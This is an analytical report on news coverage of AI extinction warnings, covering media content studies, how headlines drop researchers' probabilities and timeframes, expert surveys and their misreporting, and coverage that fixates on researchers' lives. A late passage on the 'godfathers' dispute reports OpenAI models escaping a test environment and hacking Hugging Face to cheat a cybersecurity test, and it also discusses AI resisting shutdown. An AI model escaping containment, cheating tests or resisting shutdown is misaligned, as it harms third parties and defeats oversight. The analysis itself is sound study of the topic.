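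The tone of articles varied greatly with the sources they quoted. Of the 52 articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71 per cent dwelt mainly on benefits, compared with 12 per cent of the 41 that quoted nobody with a stake. Articles that quoted a company's former employees were more critical, and 56 per cent of them dwelt mainly on costs. Vicsek and colleagues think that sources shape the story, which is likely, but a reporter who already plans a critical article will also look for former employees.

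João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that they found no systematic hype, but that all three papers tended to write as if AI's impact were unavoidable and only its direction uncertain. They think the argument over hype misses this more important habit. Journalists at all three papers also compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães argues that treating AI as inevitable has served the interests of big technology companies, and that newspapers should have given more space to people who want to resist it. If this is right, an alarming article could still suit the industry, for example by reporting that AI might kill everyone but leaving out the researcher's view that companies should therefore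 stop building it.

### Why the figures seem to disagree

The percentages differ partly because they measure different things. The 37 per cent from Roe and Perkins is the share of headlines that announce any serious disruption, including lost jobs, while the 3 per cent from Allaham and colleagues is the share of whole articles that mention an existential threat. Allaham and colleagues also found economic harms in a quarter of their articles about harms, so fears about work make up a good deal of both sets of results.

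Some studies also measure the tone of coverage over a period, while others measure how it changes, so their findings can differ without conflicting. Headlines can be mostly positive, as Sanguinetti and Palomo found, even while coverage of danger is becoming more common, as Ryazanov and colleagues found.

It is harder to reconcile Roe and Perkins, who found far more danger than good news in British headlines, with Sanguinetti and Palomo, who found more positive headlines than negative ones over much the same period. The two studies covered different countries and used different methods. Roe and Perkins had a separate category for neutral headlines, such as one about Microsoft adding a chatbot to its search engine. One of the programs that Sanguinetti and Palomo used sorted headlines by positive or negative emotion, and may well have classified that one as positive. Sanguinetti and Palomo warn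 that such software is unreliable, and give the example "Generative A.I. Is Here. Who Should Control It?", which even a person would struggle to classify.

The choice of outlets also affects the result. Ryazanov and colleagues left out newspapers that charge for access, and Allaham and colleagues lost most articles behind paywalls, while Vicsek and colleagues studied only elite newspapers. Even among these, coverage differed, with benefits dominating in 58 per cent of the Wall Street Journal's articles and 29 per cent of the Washington Post's.

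Good evidence supports the complaint about corporate optimism for the years before ChatGPT, particularly for business coverage and for articles that quote only interested parties. Some evidence supports the complaint about alarm for the first half of 2023, in British headlines and on popular free websites. But none of the counts supports the stronger claim that extinction stories crowd out everything else.

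### Emphasis and distortion

All of this evidence is about emphasis, meaning how much attention the press gives a subject and in what tone. Distortion is harder to measure because these researchers counted what outlets printed and seldom had a record of what the original speaker said to compare it with.

The threefold growth in warnings may reflect accurate reporting. The six months after ChatGPT's launch included the open letter calling for a pause and Hinton's departure from Google, and if more people were issuing warnings, a newspaper that reported them accurately would have printed more. Reporters could also have produced the growth by turning mild remarks into warnings. Ryazanov and colleagues' count would be the same in either case.

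Some of the measures could count accurate headlines as sensational. Words that express uncertainty or refer to the future raise a headline's score on Sanguinetti and Palomo's index, so a headline that keeps a researcher's "might one day" can score as more anxious than one that drops it. Similarly, Roe and Perkins call some headlines sensational because they doubt that AI is about to destroy society. Even if they are right about AI, the headline about "annihilation" could still be a fair report of what Musk said.

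Techdirt's complaint about TIME has the same weakness. The TIME sentence it objected to began with "If" and included the words "could potentially". A researcher who fears runaway AI might well accept it as a fair statement of that fear. The Techdirt writer disagreed with the idea itself, which TIME may have reported accurately.

To measure distortion, someone would have to start from the researchers' own words. They could take a set of posts, papers and interview transcripts and record each claim, along with its stated likelihood, timeframe and conditions. Then they could check which of these details remain in each article and headline, and ask readers what they took the claim to be. Myra Cheng and colleagues did part of this in 2024 for a different feature of language, the description of AI as if it were a person. They found more of it in news headlines than in the research papers behind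 the stories. Their work shows that such comparisons are possible on a large scale, but it covers research papers rather than warnings.

A count of printed articles also can't include the warnings that no editor chose to print. A newspaper that ignored nine researchers and quoted the tenth word for word would look accurate in any comparison of this kind. These counts predate the events of September 2026. Allaham and colleagues' sample ends in October 2024, almost two years before Coxon's thread, so their 3 per cent may be well below the share of AI coverage that mentions extinction now.

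## How does uncertainty get lost between the researcher and the headline?

Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger posted their warnings in full, and the first headlines followed within hours, so the warnings and headlines are easy to compare. Coxon gave a date, the end of the decade, and attributed the belief to the people building AI. Hubinger gave a probability of more than 10 per cent and a time span of ten years. Most of the headlines omitted at least one of these details.

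### What the headlines left out

Headlines often dropped the date. Axios's "Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans" would be equally true of a danger in 2028 or in 2500. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) also gives no date. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, kept the date but not the attribution. Coxon had reported what other people in the industry think, and the headline makes it look like his own forecast. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, left extinction out of the headline.

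None of these headlines gives a probability. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) begins by reporting that AI researchers have acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. That phrase could describe one chance in a billion, but Hubinger had put the chance above one in ten, so the lost detail made the warning milder. PBS similarly softened Coxon's warning, reporting that "some" people working on AI believe it could "threaten human life".

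Different estimates can look alike when their time spans are left out. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) gives Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction within three decades. In September 2026 Axios printed Hinton's figure without the three decades, as evidence that others had long shared Hubinger's position. If the risk were the same every year, a 10 per cent chance over ten years would become 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, over thirty. Hubinger's estimate is therefore more alarming than Hinton's. In Fortune, Nolan likewise described a 10 per cent figure from a 2022 survey as close to Hubinger's, although the survey question had no time limit.

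The predicted outcome can change too. The same Axios article lists a remark by Anthropic's Dario Amodei among estimates of human extinction, but he saw a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", which could happen without everyone dying.

Hubinger also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", NDTV reported, and that he worries about superintelligence produced by AI systems that improve themselves. Someone who reads only that "AI" could kill all humans may think of the chatbot on their phone. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who joined the company's board that week, stated his conditions even more carefully. He expects people to lose control permanently "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", and wrote that most people could die if that happens. Without those two conditions, advice about what companies shouldn't do becomes an unconditional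 prediction. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, went further and presented one employee's estimate as a threat from the company.

A warning that AI could cause a catastrophe sometimes becomes a claim that it will. The article by Snoswell and colleagues opens with claims that people hear about AI, including that superintelligent AI "will kill us all". It then gives Hinton's estimate, which puts the chance of that at no more than 20 per cent.

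Most of the headlines about Coxon kept the word "could", perhaps because it is short and commits nobody to anything. But "could" covers everything from one chance in a million to near certainty, so an editor can keep it and still leave out how likely the outcome is.

Even when the media report a researcher's probability accurately, readers may understand it differently. Axios points out that inside a lab, "10 per cent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas a passenger who heard that figure from Boeing's head of safety would be alarmed. Airlines' accident rates come from records of past flights, but researchers have no comparable record for human extinction. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

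### What AI Impacts asked, and what researchers answered

A single researcher's estimate at least represents one person's view. Reporters who cover a survey have to fit hundreds of different estimates into one sentence, and they usually leave out how widely those estimates vary.

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In the summer of 2022 it contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (17 per cent) replied, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). In October 2023 it contacted people who had published in six conferences and journals, and offered most of them $50 to respond. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 (15 per cent) replied.

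For one question, respondents had to assume that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

In a second, more direct question, AI Impacts asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". It gave some respondents, chosen at random, a version in which the cause was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In 2023 it added a third version, limited to the next 100 years. No respondent saw more than one version.

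| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming such machines exist | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming such machines exist | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar, from AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | Under half |
| Extinction or similar, from AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 41% to 50% |
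| Extinction or similar, from failure to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | Half |
| Extinction or similar, from failure to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% to 50% |

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. The mean is much higher here because a minority gave very high probabilities. Neither shows how much the respondents disagreed. In 2022, a quarter of those who answered the first question put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, while almost half put it at 10 per cent or more.

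The wording also affected the answers. In both years, the median probability was higher for extinction through loss of control than for extinction from AI by any means, which includes loss of control and so can't be less likely. This could have been chance in 2022, but chance is a less likely explanation for 2023, when far more people answered. AI Impacts suggests that people find an outcome more believable when it comes with a cause. Rounding probably exaggerates the effect, because people tend to answer "5" or "10" and seldom "7", so a small shift in opinion can double the median.

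Small changes in how a survey question is presented can greatly change the answers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others, in which college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Those who first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, gave estimates almost a million times lower than those who didn't. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed. Still, Grace and colleagues warn that even the combined answers to any one question aren't an accurate guide to the future.

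### From the survey to the news

Semafor's headline, *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity*, attributes the survey's median answer to researchers in general, although most of them gave some other number. It also omits that the question covered "severe disempowerment", which people could survive. The story added that nearly 58 per cent of researchers agreed that AI could have catastrophic consequences. That figure counts only those who put the chance at 5 per cent or more, and excludes anyone who gave a lower answer, such as 2 per cent, but still thought it could happen.

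IFLScience called the 5 per cent figure the mean, but the mean was 16.2 per cent. Gizmodo reported a 5 per cent chance that AI would become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity, but the median answer to the question about control was 10 per cent. Both mistakes made researchers look less worried than they were. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* tries to prevent another misreading, that about 5 per cent of researchers expect disaster.

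Grace and colleagues themselves mistakenly write that up to 51.4 per cent of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance of extinction or something similar. Elsewhere in the paper they correctly say "at least" 10 per cent. The difference matters because many respondents will have answered exactly 10 per cent. IFLScience copied the incorrect version word for word.

### How 162 answers became "half of AI researchers"

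The most famous claim from these surveys came from the 2022 control question. Sundin reports in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* that 81 of the 162 answers to that question were 10 per cent or higher.

In a presentation in early 2023, Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, told his audience that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction "from our inability to control AI". He kept the threshold and the cause but presented the answers of 162 people as the view of the whole field. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers* then reported in its headline that half of them believe AI could cause extinction. The headline dropped the 10 per cent threshold, which also made the claim too weak. If "could" means any probability above zero, the answers to the first question suggest that about three-quarters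 of researchers would agree.

In a March essay for the New York Times, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers to imagine boarding a plane after half the engineers who built it had given it a 10 per cent chance of crashing. They wrote that the survey had questioned more than 700 researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" and that half of those surveyed had put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more. But AI Impacts had chosen people because they had published at conferences, and many such authors work at universities. Only 162 of the 738 had answered the question about extinction from a failure to control AI. The essay left out that condition, so its wording matched the broader question, to which fewer than half had answered 10 per cent or more. Stuff (2023) repeated the claim the following month.

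Before the essay appeared, the journalist Kara Swisher had pointed out to Harris that the figure rested on one question with about 150 answers. He replied, "Don't trust one survey", according to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI*. The article added that only 3 per cent of the 4,271 experts contacted had answered the question "at all".

This correction is also misleading, because it suggests that nearly everyone saw the question and declined to answer. Most of the 738 never saw it, because AI Impacts randomly assigned them other questions. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, reports that in 2023 an average of 96 per cent of the people who saw a question answered it. A random group of 162 is large enough to estimate what the 738 thought to within about eight percentage points. There is more uncertainty about the 83 per cent of researchers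 who never replied to the survey.

The essay could have avoided most of its errors by using the first question, in which 48 per cent of 559 people gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. The question gave extinction as an example of such an outcome, so the writers would have had to drop their comparison with a plane crash that kills everyone on board.

### Were the questions biased?

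Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher expects. He also doubted that many respondents were analyzing risk carefully. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from effective altruism, a movement that gives high priority to existential risk.

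Dietterich's point about the assumption applies to the first question in the table. A headline about that question should state the assumption, because researchers who doubt that such machines will ever exist would give a lower figure without it. But the extinction questions don't include the assumption, and their medians are no lower. Dietterich's complaint about guesswork is harder to answer. Grace accepts that the numbers are rough, but argues that they disprove the common belief that nobody working in AI is worried.

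Grace has a better answer to the related suspicion that worried people were keener to take part. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, and about 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it. People who said they had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. Self-selection can make a large difference in other settings. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50 per cent when the audience of an event at Harvard was asked an adapted version of the question.

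Grace also acknowledges that some respondents said they had outcomes other than extinction in mind, so headlines that report the results as a "risk of extinction" can mislead.

The headline of the Scientific American article states that the survey "exaggerates" the risk, but the line underneath says only that the survey "may have been biased".

### A different question and the opposite headline

In April 2026 Elizabeth Gibney's Nature article "AI doom warnings are getting louder. Are they realistic?" reported that only 3 per cent of AI researchers name existential risk as their greatest worry, which seems to contradict AI Impacts. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a blog post about the article, dropped the word "greatest".

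The figure comes from the University College London (UCL) survey reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers, and it analysed 4,260 completed surveys. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3,718 people wrote an answer, and the team sorted the answers into about 50 categories. The largest was malicious use, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse at 9.9 per cent and misinformation at 8.8 per cent. Existential risk accounted for 3.4 per cent.

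With so many categories, each was bound to look small. The team also counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4 per cent, along with smaller categories for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment. With existential risk, these add up to at most 12 per cent, and less if some answers were counted in more than one category. Not everyone in those groups was thinking of catastrophe, but some people who listed malicious use may have been. Probably few researchers put catastrophe first, but we can't tell from these answers exactly how few.

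A researcher who sees a 10 per cent chance of extinction but worries most about election deepfakes would count among the alarmed half in the New York Times essay and among the untroubled 97 per cent in the Intelligibberish headline. The two surveys even agree on researchers' most common concern. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 about eleven possible problems, 86 per cent of respondents thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other problem.

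Each team criticises the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for a probability of extinction treats researchers as prophets and hides how varied their concerns are. Grace replies that the UCL survey had a response rate of only 4 per cent. The UCL team gives 7.6 per cent, counting people who opened the survey but didn't finish it. A survey has to ask about extinction, as AI Impacts did, to find out whether researchers consider it a real possibility. The UCL question is better for learning what they want society to deal with first.

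Intelligibberish also called the respondents "the people actually building the systems", though 77 per cent of them worked at universities or research organisations. The New York Times essay had made much the same mistake about the other survey. The sceptical blogger and the three alarmed essayists may have done this because people who build AI seem more impressive as sources than people who publish papers about it.

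### Two camps behind one average

The average also leaves out why people disagree. In Field's survey of 111 experts, those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future AI will have no goals of its own and that its operators can always switch it off. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and therefore a reason to stop anyone from switching them off.

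Many of the experts didn't know the arguments for concern. About 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas like this. Field takes this as a reason to explain the ideas better. But concern could also lead to familiarity, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers.

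This one survey could support two opposite headlines. Of the experts, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Since these add up to 120 per cent, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention, but a headline that divides experts into "worried" and "not worried" leaves out those who hold both.

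### Where exaggeration starts

Some exaggeration starts with researchers, though they often blame reporters for it. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation calls its survey results a "clear corrective to the media hype" on the same web page that gives the answer "Our survey suggests not". A blogger who took this to mean that researchers don't worry about extinction was only repeating what the scientists had implied.

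The best evidence on this comes from health news. For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (BMJ, 2014), Petroc Sumner and colleagues collected 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities. They compared the releases with the papers they described and with the 668 news stories that followed. A typical exaggeration was to announce that a food prevents a disease when the study had found only that people who eat it get the disease less often.

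A third of the press releases overstated cause and effect in this way. When they did, 81 per cent of the news stories did too, compared with 18 per cent when the press release was accurate. Press releases also exaggerated the advice readers should take from a study and what animal experiments could show about people, and the news followed a similar pattern. Sumner and colleagues found little sign that exaggeration won the universities more coverage.

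They had only observed what happened, however, and some findings may tempt both press officers and reporters to overstate them. In *Claims of causality in health news* (BMC Medicine, 2019), Rachel Adams and colleagues tested the idea with a randomised trial of 312 press releases from nine press offices. For one group of releases, the researchers proposed headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence. For another, they proposed an explicit caveat, such as a sentence saying that the study couldn't establish the cause. A third group got both changes and a fourth got neither.

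The difference between the groups was smaller than the researchers had hoped. News headlines matched the evidence in 56 per cent of cases when the researchers had proposed better wording, and in 52 per cent when they hadn't. One reason was that press officers had also begun to write more cautiously in the releases that the researchers left alone. When the researchers compared releases by what they contained rather than by group, the figures were 60 and 32 per cent. That difference is much larger, but the comparison is no longer randomised, so it is open to the same doubt as the 2014 study.

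Reporters kept caveats from press releases less often than they kept careful headlines. About 20 per cent of news stories included a caveat when the press release had one, and almost none did when it didn't. Cautious press releases got about as much coverage as the others.

### How much of this applies to AI

The finding that news follows its source material probably applies to AI coverage too. Reporters who are short of time rely on the text in front of them on any subject, and they are even less able to check a claim about extinction than one about food. The errors described above fit this pattern, including the copied "greater than 10%" and the claim about half of researchers that a headline repeated from Harris's talk.

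It is less clear whether AI researchers can add caveats to their warnings without losing coverage. The health press releases described finished studies, which news outlets cover every day. A warning from a researcher like Coxon has no study behind it and often no press office. The plain, stark wording of his thread was probably one reason it spread so far, and a version full of conditions might have reached far fewer people. Health reporters can also compare a press release with a published paper, while an AI researcher's warning may exist only as a few posts.

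Some researchers also fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, PNAS, 2020). Participants read figures on topics such as unemployment, presented alone, with a range, or with a statement that the true number might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty in both forms. The statement reduced their trust slightly, and the range had little effect.

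Unemployment has a true value, though, and statisticians have a tested method for estimating their margin of error. No such method exists for AI catastrophe, where experts' estimates run from nearly zero to 99 per cent. A reader who learns this may reasonably conclude that nobody knows, and may trust the experts less. The experiments also didn't test whether people repeat the uncertainty when they tell someone else. The results still give researchers some reason to prefer "over 10 per cent within ten years" to a bare "could", although readers may then mistake a number based on gut feeling for a measurement.

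## Why does coverage turn from the argument to the person?

A reporter who leaves out a warning's probability, time span and conditions needs other material for the story, and details of the researcher's life are the easiest to find. In the weeks after Coxon's thread, articles reported his age, when his shares would have vested and which fellowship he held in 2021. Some of these articles gave his argument only a sentence or two.

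### Why a person makes a better story

Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge argued in *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965) that an event is more likely to become news if reporters can present it as the act of particular people and its meaning is clear. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Climate Change and Journalistic Norms* (2007) found the same habit in American reporting on global warming, where a preference for personalities, drama and novelty pushed slow, general processes out of the news.

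A resignation meets all these demands. It happens on a particular day, it sets a named person against an employer, and that person usually gives something up. An estimate of a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years isn't tied to a particular day, and it will probably be the same tomorrow. An editor who wants another story will therefore get it from the person. Axios reported on Coxon's shares the day after he resigned, Gizmodo covered his "media tour", and by 24 September the online publication Pirate Wires was writing about who had booked his interviews.

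Another, more respectable reason is that careful reporters prefer facts they can verify, and many of those facts are biographical. A reporter can confirm a job title with a phone call, but could spend months on whether a superintelligent machine would resist being switched off and still have no answer.

One Associated Press story shows how much an editor can add. PBS ran Huamani's report under a headline about a resignation and a warning. Fortune ran another version, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), under a headline that described Coxon as alarmed by "what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab". The AP had written that he spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI combined. The headline also suggests that he witnessed something in particular, but he told TIME, in an interview that appears in The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that no single breakthrough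 had made him leave. He had concluded that progress was speeding up and that nobody had it under control.

### Hinton's correction

On 1 May 2023, The New York Times broke the news that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google, in Cade Metz's *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*. Metz wrote that Hinton had quit so that he could speak freely about AI's risks, and that he hadn't wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly while he still worked there. On Twitter the same day, Hinton objected that the article implied he had left in order to criticise Google. He wrote that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers without having to consider the effect on the company, and that "Google has acted very responsibly".

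In both accounts, Hinton leaves Google to speak freely, but they support different stories. In one, an insider turns against his employer, and readers will want to know what Google did wrong. In the other, a 75-year-old scientist who was ready to retire has changed his mind about a technology that many companies are building.

Hinton had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but comparing digital and biological intelligence changed his mind. Thousands of copies of an AI model can each learn something different and then combine the changes to their internal settings, so that every copy knows what any of them has learned. People can only pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and writing. Readers can assess this argument without any view on Google's conduct. Hinton's correction couldn't turn attention back to the argument because the correction was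 also about his motives.

Metz also reported that part of Hinton regretted his life's work, and other outlets emphasized this. After winning the Nobel Prize in 2024, Hinton said that he felt no guilt and would do the same again in the same circumstances, but feared that the results might be bad. TIME also asked Coxon about regret. He answered "Definitely", then added that the world had looked very different three years earlier. Long before AI, people told stories about inventors who feared their inventions, and reporters seem to look for such a story whenever a researcher leaves.

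### Sharma's job title

Mrinank Sharma led a team at Anthropic that researched safeguards, including defences against people using AI to make biological weapons. When he resigned in February 2026, some reports and many social media posts called him Anthropic's head of AI safety. Anthropic told CNN that he had been neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards.

The correction mattered because the leader of one research team sees less of the dangers than a company's head of safety does. If a head of safety resigns with a warning, readers may reasonably suspect that the person with the fullest view of those dangers has lost confidence in the company. But the false title also gave Anthropic an easy error to rebut without discussing anything in the letter.

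Sharma's letter gave reporters little to write about besides Sharma himself. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, but named no decision in which Anthropic had failed to do so. He also mentioned that he might take a degree in poetry. The BBC's headline was *AI safety leader says 'world is in peril' and quits to study poetry*. The headline is accurate enough, but it gives an unusual career change as much prominence as his warning.

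### Coxon's career, politics and shares

Coxon wrote in his first post that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. Gizmodo reported that he spent most of that time at OpenAI, where he worked on projects including the GPT-4o model. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months, while Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, found reports ranging from six weeks to four months. Coxon's own post was accurate, but readers who knew only Fortune's headline might have felt deceived when they learned how little of that time he had spent at Anthropic.

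His short stay weakens some of his claims more than others. He told TIME that people at Anthropic debated the risks openly, whereas OpenAI was guarded and had many more staff who were there for the money or hadn't thought about the stakes. His four months at Anthropic gave him little time to judge its culture. He had longer to judge OpenAI's, but the arguments about his tenure were mostly about Anthropic.

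Ben Goertzel, who runs his own projects to build human-level AI, acknowledges Coxon's ability, citing his silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and mathematics degree from Cambridge. He says he would probably hire Coxon if it weren't for his views. But he objects that newspapers told the story of a programmer frightened by his own work, when Coxon had worried about AI before he joined a lab. His evidence is Coxon's 2021 fellowship at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology", and a 2022 scholarship from a foundation that funds effective altruism. A campaign group put the scholarship at $20,159, though Goertzel admits the figure is now "online gossip" because the detailed records no longer seem to be public.

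This makes it plausible that Coxon's concern came first. But Goertzel goes further and describes him as a member of an organised group who went into the labs to change them from inside and then timed his exit for effect. Nothing in the essay shows that anyone sent or directed Coxon, and many people in AI safety have held a fellowship or grant of this kind. Anyone who accepts this theory also has to explain why someone who wanted to slow AI down spent three years making it more capable.

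The suspicion of a plot predates Coxon's thread. Ten months earlier, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytbur, 2025) reported that President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, blamed a $1 billion campaign for the public's dislike of AI. According to a reply in the newsletter Obsolete, nobody can fake 100 million views overnight, or AI companies would already have done so to make themselves popular. An industry-backed group had been offering influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to spread its message about Chinese AI. Obsolete's argument is a good one against the idea that money alone explains the thread's reach, but organisers could still have increased that reach.

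Pirate Wires made a narrower allegation in a post that SmokingJoe (2026) copied to a web forum as *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. Its unnamed sources said that DEY., a public relations firm with many clients in AI safety, had booked Coxon's interviews, although he had insisted that he wasn't working with any outside organisation. If the sources are right, his denial was false, and readers have some reason to be more careful with claims that rest on his word. But working with a publicist wouldn't make him a political operative, since companies that say AI is safe use publicists too.

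Journalists mentioned Coxon's Anthropic shares mainly as proof that he was sincere. Axios reported in its headline that he gave up his equity, and Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wrote that this protected him from the charge of profiting from Anthropic's stock market flotation. He gave up only the chance to earn the shares, because staff have to stay for six months before any vest. He also told Axios that he still owns shares in OpenAI. It is hard to say how these might bias him, because a warning that makes AI seem powerful might raise their value, while one that leads to strict regulation might lower it. His finances are therefore weaker evidence of his motives than his admirers or critics might hope.

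### The quarrel among the "godfathers"

Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are often called the "godfathers of AI", and since 2023 reporters have presented their disagreement as a family feud. That framing comes easily because LeCun once worked in Hinton's laboratory, the three shared a Turing Award, and LeCun told the BBC in June 2023 that fears of AI taking over the world were "preposterously ridiculous". That month, at the Munk Debates in Toronto, Bengio and LeCun argued opposite sides of a yes-or-no motion that AI research poses an existential threat.

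Part of the real disagreement is about whether language models can lead to human-level intelligence. LeCun thinks they can't, because text is a poor record of the physical world and because a model that writes one word (more exactly, one fragment of a word) at a time has no way to stop its errors from piling up. Suppose each fragment has a probability *e* of taking the answer somewhere it can't recover from, and that these errors are independent. The chance that an answer of *n* fragments stays on course is then

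(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1 per cent and 500 fragments, the chance that every fragment is correct is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. This argument is weak because it assumes that the model can't recover, while a system that checks its work can go back and fix a mistake. TIME reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, which would be hard to explain if errors always piled up. Mathematics consists of symbols, though, so the result has less bearing on LeCun's doubts about the physical world.

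They also disagree about what goals a very capable machine would have. Hinton argues that a system able to set its own intermediate goals will soon learn that more control helps with almost any task. LeCun replies that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, and that engineers can build objectives and guardrails into machines. Bengio doubts that anyone yet knows how to specify such objectives reliably. He has proposed an AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Hinton suggested in 2025 that machines might need something like a mother's instinct to protect people.

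Coverage usually presents the three researchers as two against one, which hides how much they agree. All three expect machines to surpass human intelligence eventually, and all three think that safety depends on how people design them. LeCun is much more confident that engineers will get the design right. Recent events bear more on that question than on the feud. In one of the July break-ins, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Nobody had asked them to do that, which is evidence for Hinton's worry, although the system lacked the kind of built-in guardrails that LeCun recommends.

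### False balance in climate coverage

The best evidence on what happens when reporters present science as a dispute comes from coverage of global warming. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Boykoff and Boykoff sampled 636 articles published between 1988 and 2002 in the New York Times, the Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times and the Wall Street Journal, and sorted them by how each treated the human contribution to warming.

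| Treatment of the human contribution | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human causes and natural variation | 52.7% |
| Both views, with more weight on human causes | 35.3% |
| Mainly doubt about human causes | 6.2% |
| Human causes only | 5.9% |

Scientists had largely agreed by then that people were contributing to global warming, so more than half of the articles misled readers about what experts thought. The reporters had followed the rule of quoting both sides and letting the reader decide, which works well for politics.

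Readers may not correct for this even if they have the numbers. In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Derek Koehler (2016) showed people how many economists on a panel took each side of an issue. Some participants also read a comment from an expert on each side. Despite having the counts, they were worse than the other participants at distinguishing issues on which the experts nearly all agreed from issues on which they were divided.

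Newspapers have since improved. McAllister and colleagues (2021) studied 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from five countries, and judged that about 90 per cent represented the science accurately. The wider media did less well. Petersen and colleagues (2019) compared 386 prominent climate contrarians with 386 leading climate scientists, and found that the contrarians appeared in 49 per cent more media articles overall, but only 1 per cent more in mainstream outlets.

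The charge of false balance does not apply directly to AI, because it requires a consensus that the coverage misrepresents, and AI researchers have none. In the AI Impacts surveys, roughly half put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10 per cent or more, depending on the question. An article that quotes Hinton and LeCun at equal length may therefore represent the field fairly well, but it leaves out everyone in between, such as a researcher who thinks the risk is 2 per cent and worth a large research programme. Koehler's experiment suggests that adding the survey figures would help less than one might expect.

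### When the person does matter

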